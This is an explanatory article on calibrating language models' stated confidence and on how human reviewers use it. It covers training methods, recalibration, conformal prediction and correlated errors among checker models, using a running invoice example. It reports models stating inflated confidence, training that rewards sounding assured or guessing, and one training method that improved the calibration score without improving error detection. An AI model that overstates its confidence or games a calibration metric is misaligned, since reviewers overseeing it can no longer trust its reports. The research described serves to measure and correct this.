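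The fact that the probes are nearly perpendicular is weaker evidence than it sounds, because almost any two random directions are close to perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Perpendicular probes can also make similar predictions if the activations vary along both directions together. In a more telling experiment, Miao and Ungar added a fixed pattern to Mistral-7B's activations while it was stating its confidence about mathematics problems. Average stated confidence was 64.7% without the addition, which could lower it to 23.1% or raise it to 99.0%. The model was not solving the problems in this test, so its stated confidence changed while its ability stayed the same.

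How the models were asked also mattered. When they only rated their chance of answering correctly, the directions for confidence and accuracy were weakly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When they solved the problem and rated themselves in the same response, the directions became opposed, reaching −0.63. If the same holds for larger models, which has not been tested, a confidence figure at the end of a long explanation could be less reliable than one requested separately. However, the ConfidenceBench results suggest that the best large models make better use of the information they have.

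Training also contributes to the problem. Miao and Ungar cite earlier work in which instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback pushed stated confidence further towards the top of the scale, probably because people rate assured answers more highly and the model learns to sound assured. However, Cacioli cites Tian and colleagues (2023), who found that such models' stated confidence can be better calibrated than the probabilities they assign to their answers.

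Ordinary grading also rewards guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and declining earns nothing, so a model trained or selected on such tests learns to guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) argues that every major benchmark had encouraged this. Its own scoring subtracts a point for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. A nine-point penalty would be needed to discourage answers with less than a 90% chance of being right.

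### Rewarding accurate confidence

If a developer rewards a model only for right answers, its stated confidence has no effect on the reward, so nothing in the training corrects it. Damani and colleagues (2026) changed this by adding the Brier score to the reward in a method called RLCR. As Wang, Luo and colleagues describe it, the reward for one response is

reward = *y* − (*p* − *y*)²

A right answer with a stated confidence of 99% gets a reward of almost 1. A wrong answer gets −0.98 at 99% confidence and −0.09 at 30%. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.7 − 0.21, or 0.49, when its stated confidence is 70%, and about 0.41 when its stated confidence is 99%.

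More generally, if the stated confidence is *p* and the chance of being right is *q*, the expected reward is *q* − *q*(1 − *p*)² − (1 − *q*)*p*². This is highest when *p* equals *q*, where it comes to *q*². Since *q*² grows with *q*, choosing the answer most likely to be right also raises the expected reward. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns zero.

During training, the model writes several responses to the same question, each with its reasoning, an answer and a confidence level. A program checks the answers and calculates the rewards. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If two responses give the same wrong answer, one at 90% confidence and one at 30%, the second gets a higher reward, so the model learns to state lower confidence on such questions.

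Wang, Luo and colleagues found a weakness in this process in September 2026. The model can learn only from confidence values that it states, and before training it hardly ever states low ones. They collected ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. For each model, fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 50%, even though many were wrong. If every response to a hard question has a stated confidence of 95%, none receives a higher reward for caution.

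The effect is easy to calculate. In a simplified version of the training, the push towards a confidence value is

push = how often the model states the value × (its expected reward − the average expected reward)

If a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, the confidence part of its expected reward is −0.63 for stating 95% confidence and −0.21 for stating 30%. When half its responses state 95% and half state 30%, the training push towards 30% is about 0.106. When 99 out of 100 responses state 95% and one states 30%, the push is about 0.004, or 25 times weaker. Training therefore corrects overconfidence most slowly when the model is almost always overconfident.

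When Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model shifted its stated confidence among a few high values until the average roughly matched its accuracy, but it did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a harder mathematics test, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. A company that looked only at ECE would have judged the training a success, even though the stated confidence did not help a reviewer find errors any better than before.

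Their remedy, CalibSFT, is an extra training stage before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and the researchers replace the confidence stated in each response with a target. The target is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the score for that response, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If the model solves a question in 30 of 50 attempts, its right responses get a target of 80% and its wrong ones get 30%, so the average across all 50 is still 60%. The researchers then train on equal numbers of examples for each target value, because otherwise 61% of the targets would be either 0% or 100%. The model learns reasoning only from the right responses but learns confidence from all of them. On 16 benchmarks, adding this stage improved both calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement learning methods,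 with similar accuracy.

Cacioli found the same thing by accident. His preregistered plan trained Gemma 3 4B only on questions where its most frequent answer was right. Almost all the target confidences were therefore high, and the AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. When he included questions the model usually got wrong, the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control that used the same targets but mismatched them with the questions stayed at chance, so the improvement did not come from practice with the format.

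Even the successful version was not well calibrated. The model had learned to output a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Its answers at 95% were right 77.1% of the time, and those at 5% were right 22.3%. Its accuracy on the trivia questions also fell by 7.5 points. Cacioli treats the result as exploratory because he found the fix only after the planned experiment had failed.

### Getting a better number without training

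Most companies can't retrain the model they use, but they can ask it differently. Wang and Stengel-Eskin's method, called DINCO, corrects for suggestibility by asking about the alternatives too. In its simplest form,

corrected confidence = confidence in the answer ÷ total confidence in the answer and its alternatives

If the confidences add up to less than 1, the method leaves the original confidence unchanged. Suppose an assistant reads a smudged invoice and is 90% confident that the amount due is £41,000. Asked separately, it is 60% confident that the amount is £4,100. The two confidences add up to 1.5, so the corrected confidence in £41,000 is 0.9 ÷ 1.5, or 60%, which gives the reviewer a reason to look at the scan.

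In practice, the model has to generate the alternatives, and a second model reduces the weight of any that repeat each other or don't contradict the answer. DINCO then averages the corrected confidence with a measure of how often the model gives the same answer when asked again. Wang and Stengel-Eskin report that DINCO's ECE was lower than that of the best existing method for each task, by 0.077 and 0.092 on two sets of factual questions and by 0.055 on written biographies. DINCO with 10 calls to the model did better than repeating the question 100 times.

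Asking a model the same question repeatedly is a limited check because it can make the same mistake every time. In Cacioli's calibration set of 2,000 trivia questions, Gemma 3 4B answered 729 incorrectly on all ten attempts. DINCO's correction also has little effect if the assistant misreads a scan and finds every other reading implausible, because its total confidence across the readings will be close to 1. DINCO therefore helps more when a model is confident about something it doesn't know than when it firmly believes something false.

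### Whether good calibration carries over

The best models are now well calibrated on some tests. Claude Opus 4.6 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.069 on ConfidenceBench, close to the human volunteer's 0.053, and its confidence clearly separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

The *Humanity's Last Exam* entry reports that the same model, in its "Thinking" setting, has a calibration error of 46 points on that test. The two tests use different formulas, but that can't explain a gap this large. The model was slightly underconfident on the first test and far too confident on the second. A good calibration score quoted by a supplier therefore describes only how the model did on a particular set of questions with a particular prompt.

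Calibration can also change when the model and prompt don't, because it depends on which cases arrive. Suppose a large supplier switches to new billing software and starts sending duplicates under new invoice numbers. If the assistant can't distinguish these from valid invoices, it will keep stating 99% confidence, and errors among the invoices given that rating might rise from 21 to 42, raising the error rate from 3% to 6%. A company can notice this only by comparing the assistant's stated confidence with checked outcomes from its own work.

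None of these benchmarks covers an agent that completes a long task and then rates the finished result, though many reviewers now have to approve such work. If an agent takes 20 steps and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 82%. An agent that reported 99% for the whole job because every step looked safe would be overconfident by 17 points. But an agent that tests its own work can fix some of its mistakes, so its true success rate might be higher than 82%. A good score on single questions gives a reviewer little help in judging which effect is larger.

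## How reviewers read a statement of confidence

Even a well-calibrated model can leave a reviewer badly informed, because most assistants answer without giving a percentage and the reviewer has to judge from the text how likely the answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how well people do this.

The experiments compared a model's internal confidence in its answers with readers' confidence in them. For exam questions, internal confidence was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. For trivia, it was the probability the model assigned to "true" when asked whether its own answer was true. Readers estimated the chance that the answer was right, based on the question and the model's explanation. Each of the 301 participants judged 40 answers, mostly to questions they couldn't have answered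 alone. In the first experiment, 122 of them read the explanations that the models wrote by default. The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

| | Model's internal confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.746 | 0.602 |
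| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Readers did only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions, where GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were right only about half the time. The models therefore had useful information about their errors that was missing from their explanations. The gap may be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions on which the models' internal confidence varied widely, which makes right and wrong answers easier to separate.

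In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations of three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words, the short ones 34, and the shortest 9. The shortest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", with no reasons. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest.

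People also infer confidence from behaviour. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming ran seven experiments in which a total of 506 participants watched humans and AI systems make choices and rated how confident each seemed. Participants attributed more confidence to quick or apparently easy answers. They did so even when the inference was unjustified, according to HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap*, which reports an interview with Colombatto. Participants also rated AI systems as more confident than humans who behaved identically, though the difference was smaller when the task was to recognise emotions. Speed is a poor guide to an invoice assistant's reliability, because response time depends partly on how busy the servers are.

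### Words and numbers

Explicit wording has a much clearer effect. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the explanations began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and readers' confidence rose and fell accordingly. The researchers varied the wording regardless of the model's internal confidence, then estimated the effect of honest wording using only the judgments in which the two matched. In this subset, readers' confidence was better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than with the default explanations.

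The simulation is good evidence that wording can convey a model's confidence, but no participant used a system whose wording consistently matched its internal confidence. People who used such a system might learn to take "not sure" more seriously, or they might stop noticing it.

Verbal expressions of confidence are also imprecise. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases. They did so 4% of the time for "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". But the rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% for "I'm pretty certain it's", though few writers would intend a difference between the two. Even "I would answer it's", which makes no claim to certainty, had a rate of 68%. These rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so the smaller differences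 may be due to chance.

A percentage avoids this ambiguity, but people often misread percentages too. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, cite research in which even experts misinterpreted numerical and visual statements of uncertainty, while people found verbal ones more intuitive. They therefore tested verbal hedges on 404 people answering difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Some had no AI help. The others saw AI answers from a fictional search engine with no hedges, with first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but…", or with impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but…".

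First-person hedges made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it, and their own answers became more accurate. Further analysis suggested that they accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The difference between the two kinds of hedge could be due to chance, so these results don't establish that first-person wording is better.

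Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges at random to right and wrong answers, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. The gain in accuracy must have come from how people reacted to the hedges, perhaps by relying more on other sources. The same caution could reduce accuracy if the system were nearly always right. Microsoft's design guide recommends first-person hedges based on this study, and its examples include "I am 60% confident that…". Kim and colleagues tested only verbal hedges, so the evidence for numerical hedges is weaker.

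### Why better-informed reviewers may not decide better

When the models' wording matched their internal confidence, participants in Steyvers's experiments judged the models' reliability more accurately, but did not answer the exam questions more accurately themselves. They could recognise a doubtful answer without knowing the right one. Across all the questions, participants chose a different answer from the model's 18% of the time. In those cases, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%.

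An earlier experiment found the same pattern with numerical statements of confidence. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict whether a person in American census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about the person, such as age and occupation, made a prediction, and then chose between it and the model's. Some also saw a well-calibrated confidence figure for the model's prediction, in the form "correct 8 times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one".

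People who saw the model's confidence used it sensibly. They switched to the model's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, and perhaps slightly less often when it was below 60%. People who didn't see it switched about equally often at every confidence level. But the final predictions of those who saw it were no more accurate. Only nine people took part in each of the eight versions of the experiment, so it could have missed a small improvement.

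Zhang and colleagues suggest that people and the model found the same cases hard. A short calculation shows why this matters. On a question with two options, exactly one side is right whenever the reviewer and the system disagree, so

system's accuracy − reviewer's accuracy = share of cases where only the system is right − share where only the reviewer is right

If the system is more accurate than the reviewer at a given confidence level, it is also right in most of their disagreements at that level. In this experiment, the model was more accurate than the participants at every level, so switching to its answer was usually the better choice even when its confidence was 55%. At high confidence, people and the model rarely disagreed, so the extra switching changed few answers. A low confidence figure can improve such decisions only if the reviewer knows something that makes their judgment better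 than the system's in some of the low-confidence cases.

A reviewer who can investigate is in a better position because they can get that extra knowledge. Of the 1,000 invoices in the previous section, 300 had a stated confidence of 70% or 90%, and these included 29 of the 50 bad invoices. Investigating all 300 would catch those 29 if every check worked, while investigating 300 invoices at random would catch about 15. Using the stated confidence to choose which invoices to investigate therefore nearly doubles the number of bad ones caught with the same number of checks, even though the confidence is badly calibrated.

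However, the other 21 bad invoices are among the 700 rated 99%, and even a perfectly calibrated figure for that group would not show which invoices are bad. To find them, the reviewer needs other information, such as a phone call in which the supplier denied changing its bank details.

Kim and colleagues cite other experiments which found that displaying uncertainty does improve decisions. In Bansal and colleagues (2021), people did better at classifying the sentiment of texts and answering questions when they saw an AI's numerical confidence. In Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), seeing the range of likely values behind a system's house-price estimates made people slow down and think more analytically. These results fit the calculation if the participants had useful knowledge of their own or worked harder on the doubtful cases.

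### When calibrated confidence misleads a particular reviewer

Reviewers may find it hard to combine an AI's calibrated confidence with their own knowledge, even when that knowledge is useful. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, started from earlier findings that people sometimes make better decisions with uncalibrated confidence figures than with calibrated ones. They assumed that a rational decision-maker becomes more willing to act as the AI's confidence or their own increases. They proved that in some situations no such decision-maker can make the best decisions, even if the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is a valid guide.

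In the invoice example, suppose the assistant always states its confidence as either 99% or 91%, and both figures are exactly right on average. The reviewer also notices whether an invoice looks normal or odd.

| | Looks normal to the reviewer | Looks odd to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant states 99%** | 480 invoices, 0 bad | 20 invoices, 5 bad (25%) |
| **Assistant states 91%** | 250 invoices, 35 bad (14%) | 250 invoices, 10 bad (4%) |

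Such a pattern could arise if poor scans were mostly harmless but lowered the assistant's confidence and looked odd to the reviewer. Duplicates from familiar suppliers might lower the assistant's confidence but look normal to the reviewer, and the assistant might be confident about a few skilful forgeries that look odd to the reviewer. The reviewer's impression is still informative overall, since 5.6% of odd-looking invoices are bad, compared with 4.8% of normal-looking ones.

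If an investigation costs a tenth of the loss from a bad payment, the reviewer should investigate any invoice with more than a 10% chance of being bad. This takes 270 investigations and catches 40 bad invoices. But it requires the reviewer to investigate odd-looking invoices when the assistant is more confident and pay them when it is less confident, which few people would think of doing. The natural rule, investigating every odd-looking invoice, also takes 270 investigations but catches only 15 bad invoices. In this example, every rule that fits the assumption about rational decision-makers either costs more than it saves or amounts to paying everything unchecked.

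The proof shows that such situations exist but doesn't show that they are common. They can arise even when the AI makes the best possible use of its information, because the person may have information that the AI lacks. The remedy is to make the AI's confidence compatible with the person's, so that the chance of a good outcome never falls when either rises. One way is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the AI's figures separately for each level of the person's confidence. For odd-looking invoices, the assistant's 99% would become 75% and its 91% would become 96%. For normal-looking ones, 99% would become 100% and 91% would become 86%. The system would need the reviewer's impression of the invoice before stating its confidence.

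Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea in a card game with 703 people. In each round, a computer picked one card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Players saw 21 cards from the pile, guessed the colour of the chosen card and gave their confidence. They then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. Three groups had the same perfectly calibrated AI, but the researchers biased the selection of visible cards to change how well the AI's confidence fitted with the players' own.

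When players' first guess was not the best one, they switched to the best one at least 15 percentage points more often in the two groups with good alignment than in the group with poor alignment. But changing the visible cards also changed how much the players knew, so alignment may not explain the whole difference. A fourth group provides a cleaner test because its members saw cards selected in the same way as the poorly aligned group, but with AI figures that the researchers had adjusted by multicalibration. The adjustment improved final guesses by only about 2 percentage points, and the evidence for any improvement was weak when players had first guessed badly. It had removed less than half of the worst misalignment, so a better adjustment might achieve more.

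### When an AI answer replaces "I don't know"

These methods assume that reviewers form their own confidence independently of the AI. That confidence affects how they use advice. In the visual-puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, each extra point of confidence people had before seeing the AI's answer reduced their odds of switching to a conflicting answer by about 42%. But an AI can also change people's confidence in themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which participants' self-confidence followed the confidence that an AI expressed, and the effect continued after the AI was gone. Immediate feedback on their answers reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

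*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people with access to AI still admit that they don't know something. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong, so the experiments measure how people respond to bad advice, not how often AI gives it.

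In the first two experiments, some participants could ask the AI for help. Those without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while those with access declined 6% and 3%. In the next three experiments, some participants also earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining.

| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
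|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no incentive | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, incentive | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no incentive | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, incentive with reminders | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no incentive | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, incentive with reminders | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the three studies, people with no incentive answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it, so some must have abandoned answers they would have got right. Only Study 2 measured confidence. Among people with no incentive, it averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. The results were much the same in Study 4, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does in most approval queues.

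Incentives helped somewhat. People who could choose whether to ask the AI did so less often, and everyone with AI answered more questions correctly. In Study 3, the share of questions that people with AI declined rose from 2% to 8%, far below the 41% among people without it. The table implies that people with an incentive lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions in Study 3 with AI, and about 3 cents without it.

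Given what they believed, participants with both AI and an incentive were reasonable to answer. A right answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10 cents, so answering paid whenever the chance of being right was above 50%, and their average confidence was 73.5. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable, but the participants didn't know it was unreliable. Their mistake was to trust the AI on these questions. That trust wasn't absurd, since newer models such as GPT-5.5 often answered most of the six questions correctly.

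A reviewer who can't judge an invoice should likewise investigate it or pass it to a colleague instead of approving it. Nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers become as rare when the AI is usually right, as an invoice assistant would be. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants who rejected the AI's answers had checked them elsewhere.

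## Measuring confidence independently of the model

A company can find out how often its assistant is right by checking a random sample of the assistant's recommendations against the facts. This is called independent calibration because the figure comes from checked outcomes, not from the model's statements about itself. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) write in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that a language model's calibration has to come from outside the model. All three are affiliated with the company Duo Dimensio and argue for replacing language models in quantitative work with another kind of model, but this point doesn't depend on that argument. They also cite guidance that American banks should have models independently validated, including by analyzing outcomes, and monitor them on an ongoing basis.

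### From logged recommendations to a measured rate

The procedure has six steps.

1. The company logs each recommendation as the assistant makes it, with its stated confidence, the type of case, and the versions of the model and prompt.
2. It draws a random sample from the log, including cases that reviewers rejected.
3. Checkers work out the right decision for each sampled case from the records, without seeing the assistant's recommendation, explanation or confidence.
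4. An analyst compares the two and calculates how often the assistant was right in each confidence group and for each type of case.
5. The approval screen shows reviewers this measured rate in place of the stated confidence.
6. The company repeats the exercise after every change to the model or the prompt.

The third step is the easiest to skip. A checker who reads the assistant's explanation first may be persuaded by it, as many participants in the earlier experiments were. If this made checkers miss 7 of the 21 errors among the 700 invoices rated 99%, the measured error rate for that group would be 2% instead of 3%, and the count would leave out the most persuasive errors. For the same reason, the company can't assume that an invoice is correct because a reviewer approved it in the ordinary course of work.

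For the 1,000 invoices, the fifth step replaces 99%, 90% and 70% with the observed 97%, 93% and 85%. As calculated earlier, this lowers the Brier score from 0.0489 to 0.0461. That drop slightly overstates the improvement, because the new figures were calculated from the same invoices used to test them. A fair test would apply the new figures to later invoices.

Breaking the results down by case type can show where the errors are concentrated. Suppose 100 of the 700 invoices rated 99% came from suppliers that had recently changed their billing software, and these contained 15 of the 21 errors. The error rate would be 15% for those suppliers and 1% for the rest. Reviewers shown 97% for all 700 invoices would be likely to trust those 100 too much and the other 600 too little.

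*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) notes that standard recalibration methods correct the confidence number but provide no way to change the model's wording to match. An explanation could therefore still begin "I am certain" next to a measured rate of 85%. The company can instruct the assistant to omit such phrases, or remove them before the reviewer sees the text.

### How many cases to check

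If the 1,000 checked invoices are a random sample of the assistant's work, the observed error rates are estimates, and those for smaller groups are less certain.

| Stated confidence | Invoices checked | Wrong | Observed error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 700 | 21 | 3% | 2.0% to 4.5% |
| 90% | 200 | 14 | 7% | 4.2% to 11.4% |
| 70% | 100 | 15 | 15% | 9.3% to 23.3% |

The first interval lies entirely above 1%, so the assistant's overconfidence at 99% is unlikely to be the result of chance in the sample. The third interval is too wide for a reviewer to tell whether one in ten recommendations in the 70% group is wrong or one in five. If that difference matters, the company can check more invoices from that group, as long as it still picks them at random.

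A sample without any errors doesn't show that the error rate is zero. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the rule of three:

highest plausible error rate after *n* checks without an error ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

To claim an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the company needs about 300 checked cases without a single error. It needs about 470 cases if there is one error, and about 630 if there are two. Even an assistant with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would fail the 300-case test 78% of the time by making at least one error.

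*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) used the exact version of this calculation, the Clopper–Pearson bound, to decide when a model could answer without human review. The study tested 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters on two question sets, one covering school science and the other inviting common misconceptions, with 200 checked questions for each. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set qualified when the permitted error rate was 20%, and none did at 10%. The best model later got 8.1% of the science questions wrong, so it may well have met the 10% standard, but 200 questions were too few to establish this.

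### Recalibrating with a formula

The invoice assistant uses only three confidence values, so the company can look up the observed rate for each. An assistant that used 50 values would leave too few checked cases at each value. The usual solution is to fit a formula that turns any stated confidence into an estimated rate.

Temperature scaling has one adjustable number, *T*. In terms of odds, it is

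recalibrated odds = (stated odds)^(1/*T*)

A confidence of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. If *T* is 2, the recalibrated odds are about 10 to 1, or 91%. The company chooses the *T* that best fits its checked cases. Temperature scaling assumes that a model is overconfident everywhere or underconfident everywhere, so no single *T* fits here. Turning 99% into 97% needs a *T* of about 1.3, while turning 70% into 85% needs about 0.5.

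Platt scaling adds a second adjustable number:

recalibrated odds = *B* × (stated odds)^*a*

With *a* = 0.45 and *B* = 4.26, this converts the assistant's three values to 97.1%, 92.0% and 86.2%, all close to the observed rates.

Platt scaling's second parameter matters most for models that are usually wrong. Temperature scaling can't bring a stated confidence of 95% below 50%, because it keeps odds above 1 above 1. Gemma 3 1B answered only 25.5% of Shen's science questions correctly, and its expected calibration error was 0.687. Temperature scaling reduced this error to 0.262, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030.

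Isotonic regression assumes only that the true rate never falls as stated confidence rises. It keeps the observed rates where they follow this order and merges neighbouring groups where they don't. Suppose the assistant had been right on 90 of the 100 invoices rated 70%, but on only 170 of the 200 rated 90%. Isotonic regression would give both groups the combined rate of 87%. When there are few checked cases, this merging can erase useful distinctions. In Shen's experiments, isotonic regression reduced an average of 20 confidence levels to about five, and sometimes to one.

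None of these methods changes the model's answers. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) notes this about its own tests on Llama 3.3 70B. Shen proves that a formula that preserves the order of the confidence values cannot improve discrimination. Gemma 3 1B's recalibrated figures were accurate on average, but with an AUROC of 0.516 they hardly helped anyone find the wrong answers.

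A company can also give the checked results back to the model. In *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), models answered practice questions, received scores for their stated confidence, and then answered new questions with access to a summary of their record. Across four models and three sets of questions, this cut average expected calibration error by 58%. The new confidence figures still come from the model itself, so the company would have to audit them like the old ones.

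### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction gives the reviewer a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. Suppose the assistant also assigns each invoice to one of 12 cost accounts, with a probability for each. The company first checks 99 invoices and gives each a score:

score = 1 − probability the model gave to the right account

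It then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as its threshold. In general, for *n* checked cases and a permitted miss rate of α, the threshold is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If the 90th score is 0.8, the set for a new invoice includes every account with a probability of at least 20%. If the model gives a laptop repair a probability of 60% for "equipment", 30% for "maintenance" and little for anything else, the reviewer would see those two accounts.

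The guarantee holds whatever the model's accuracy, because a poor model produces larger sets. But it requires the checked cases and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning they come from the same mixture in no particular order. It also holds only on average over all cases, so always offering the single answer "pay" would meet a 90% target for the 1,000 invoices without identifying any of the bad ones.

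Coverage often falls when the new cases differ from the checked ones. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, set thresholds using exam questions in one subject and applied them to another, in 272 combinations. For all 16 models, coverage was well below the 90% target in some combinations, and for several models it was below the target in more than half.

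Their remedy gives more weight to the checked cases that most resemble the new ones. This raised coverage, especially where the shortfall was worst, but also made the sets somewhat larger. The method needs a batch of new cases but not their answers, so a company could use it as soon as its mix of invoices changed. It would help much less if duplicates began to arrive under new invoice numbers, because the software would treat them like ordinary invoices that the assistant usually gets right.

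*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) adapts conformal prediction to an unknown mix of case types. In its tests of methods for detecting made-up answers, standard conformal prediction came close to the target on average, but its results varied more across mixes than the adapted method's.

The guarantee can also fail when the cases and the model stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight small models, varying only the numerical precision of their parameters, which operators reduce to save memory, and the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable answer. On a difficult exam, average coverage was 90.2% when the settings matched those used to set the threshold and 63.9% when they didn't.

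That drop is so large partly because changing the temperature changes every probability while the threshold stays fixed. In other combinations of model and test, the drop was mild or coverage rose above the target. Stated confidence can also depend on settings. In tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, GPT-5's Brier score was 0.117 at standard reasoning effort and 0.141 at low effort. The sixth step of the procedure should therefore cover settings, including any that the supplier changes.

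A company can make this repetition less work by keeping the cases it has checked. When a new model arrives, the company can run the old invoices through it and compare its answers with the decisions already established. The company still needs to add new invoices regularly, since old ones don't contain new kinds of error, and results will look too good if developers keep adjusting a prompt to suit the same cases.

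### Asking the model again

Another way to estimate confidence is to put the same question to the model several times:

agreement = number of responses giving the most common answer ÷ number of responses

If an assistant reads a smudged total as £41,000 in seven attempts out of ten and as £4,100 in the other three, agreement is 70%. Measuring agreement requires no access to the model's probabilities, but each extra attempt costs money. The method also works only if the model's answers vary when it is likely to be wrong.

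In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested whether a model is more likely to be correct when it repeatedly gives the same answer. The data were 265,000 responses that students had collected for a graduate course, 50 for each question and setup. Agreement was higher for correct answers in all 12 comparisons, but the link was weak. On difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time for 77% of the questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, 28% were wrong. The students had not recorded the exact model versions, but Ding repeated part of the comparison with recorded versions and again found that GPT-4.1 was more consistent than the smaller model but not more accurate.

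Unlike many newer models, these don't write long reasoning before answering. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched such reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. On one set of mathematics problems, for example, the rate rose from 30% to 49%. The models also made fewer mistakes, which left fewer hard cases where a vote among their responses could fail, but the remaining mistakes were more consistent and so more likely to look like firm knowledge.

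A model sometimes makes the same error in every response to a question. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found that these repeated errors were about as common or slightly more common in larger models, while errors that varied between responses were much rarer. They tested a detector that measures how much the responses differ in meaning. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, its AUROC was 0.88 for distinguishing right answers from varying errors, but 0.46, slightly worse than chance, for distinguishing right answers from repeated errors.

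The company therefore needs to test agreement the same way it tests stated confidence, by sorting its checked cases by level of agreement and measuring how often the assistant was right at each level. When the assistant recommends payment ten times out of ten, it may still be right in only 96% of such cases.

### A second model as checker

A company might instead ask a different model to check each recommendation. This check is less useful the more often the two models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against the 33% expected if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different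 companies. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time when both were wrong.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged which of two responses was better, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. They made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

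equivalent number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × average correlation)

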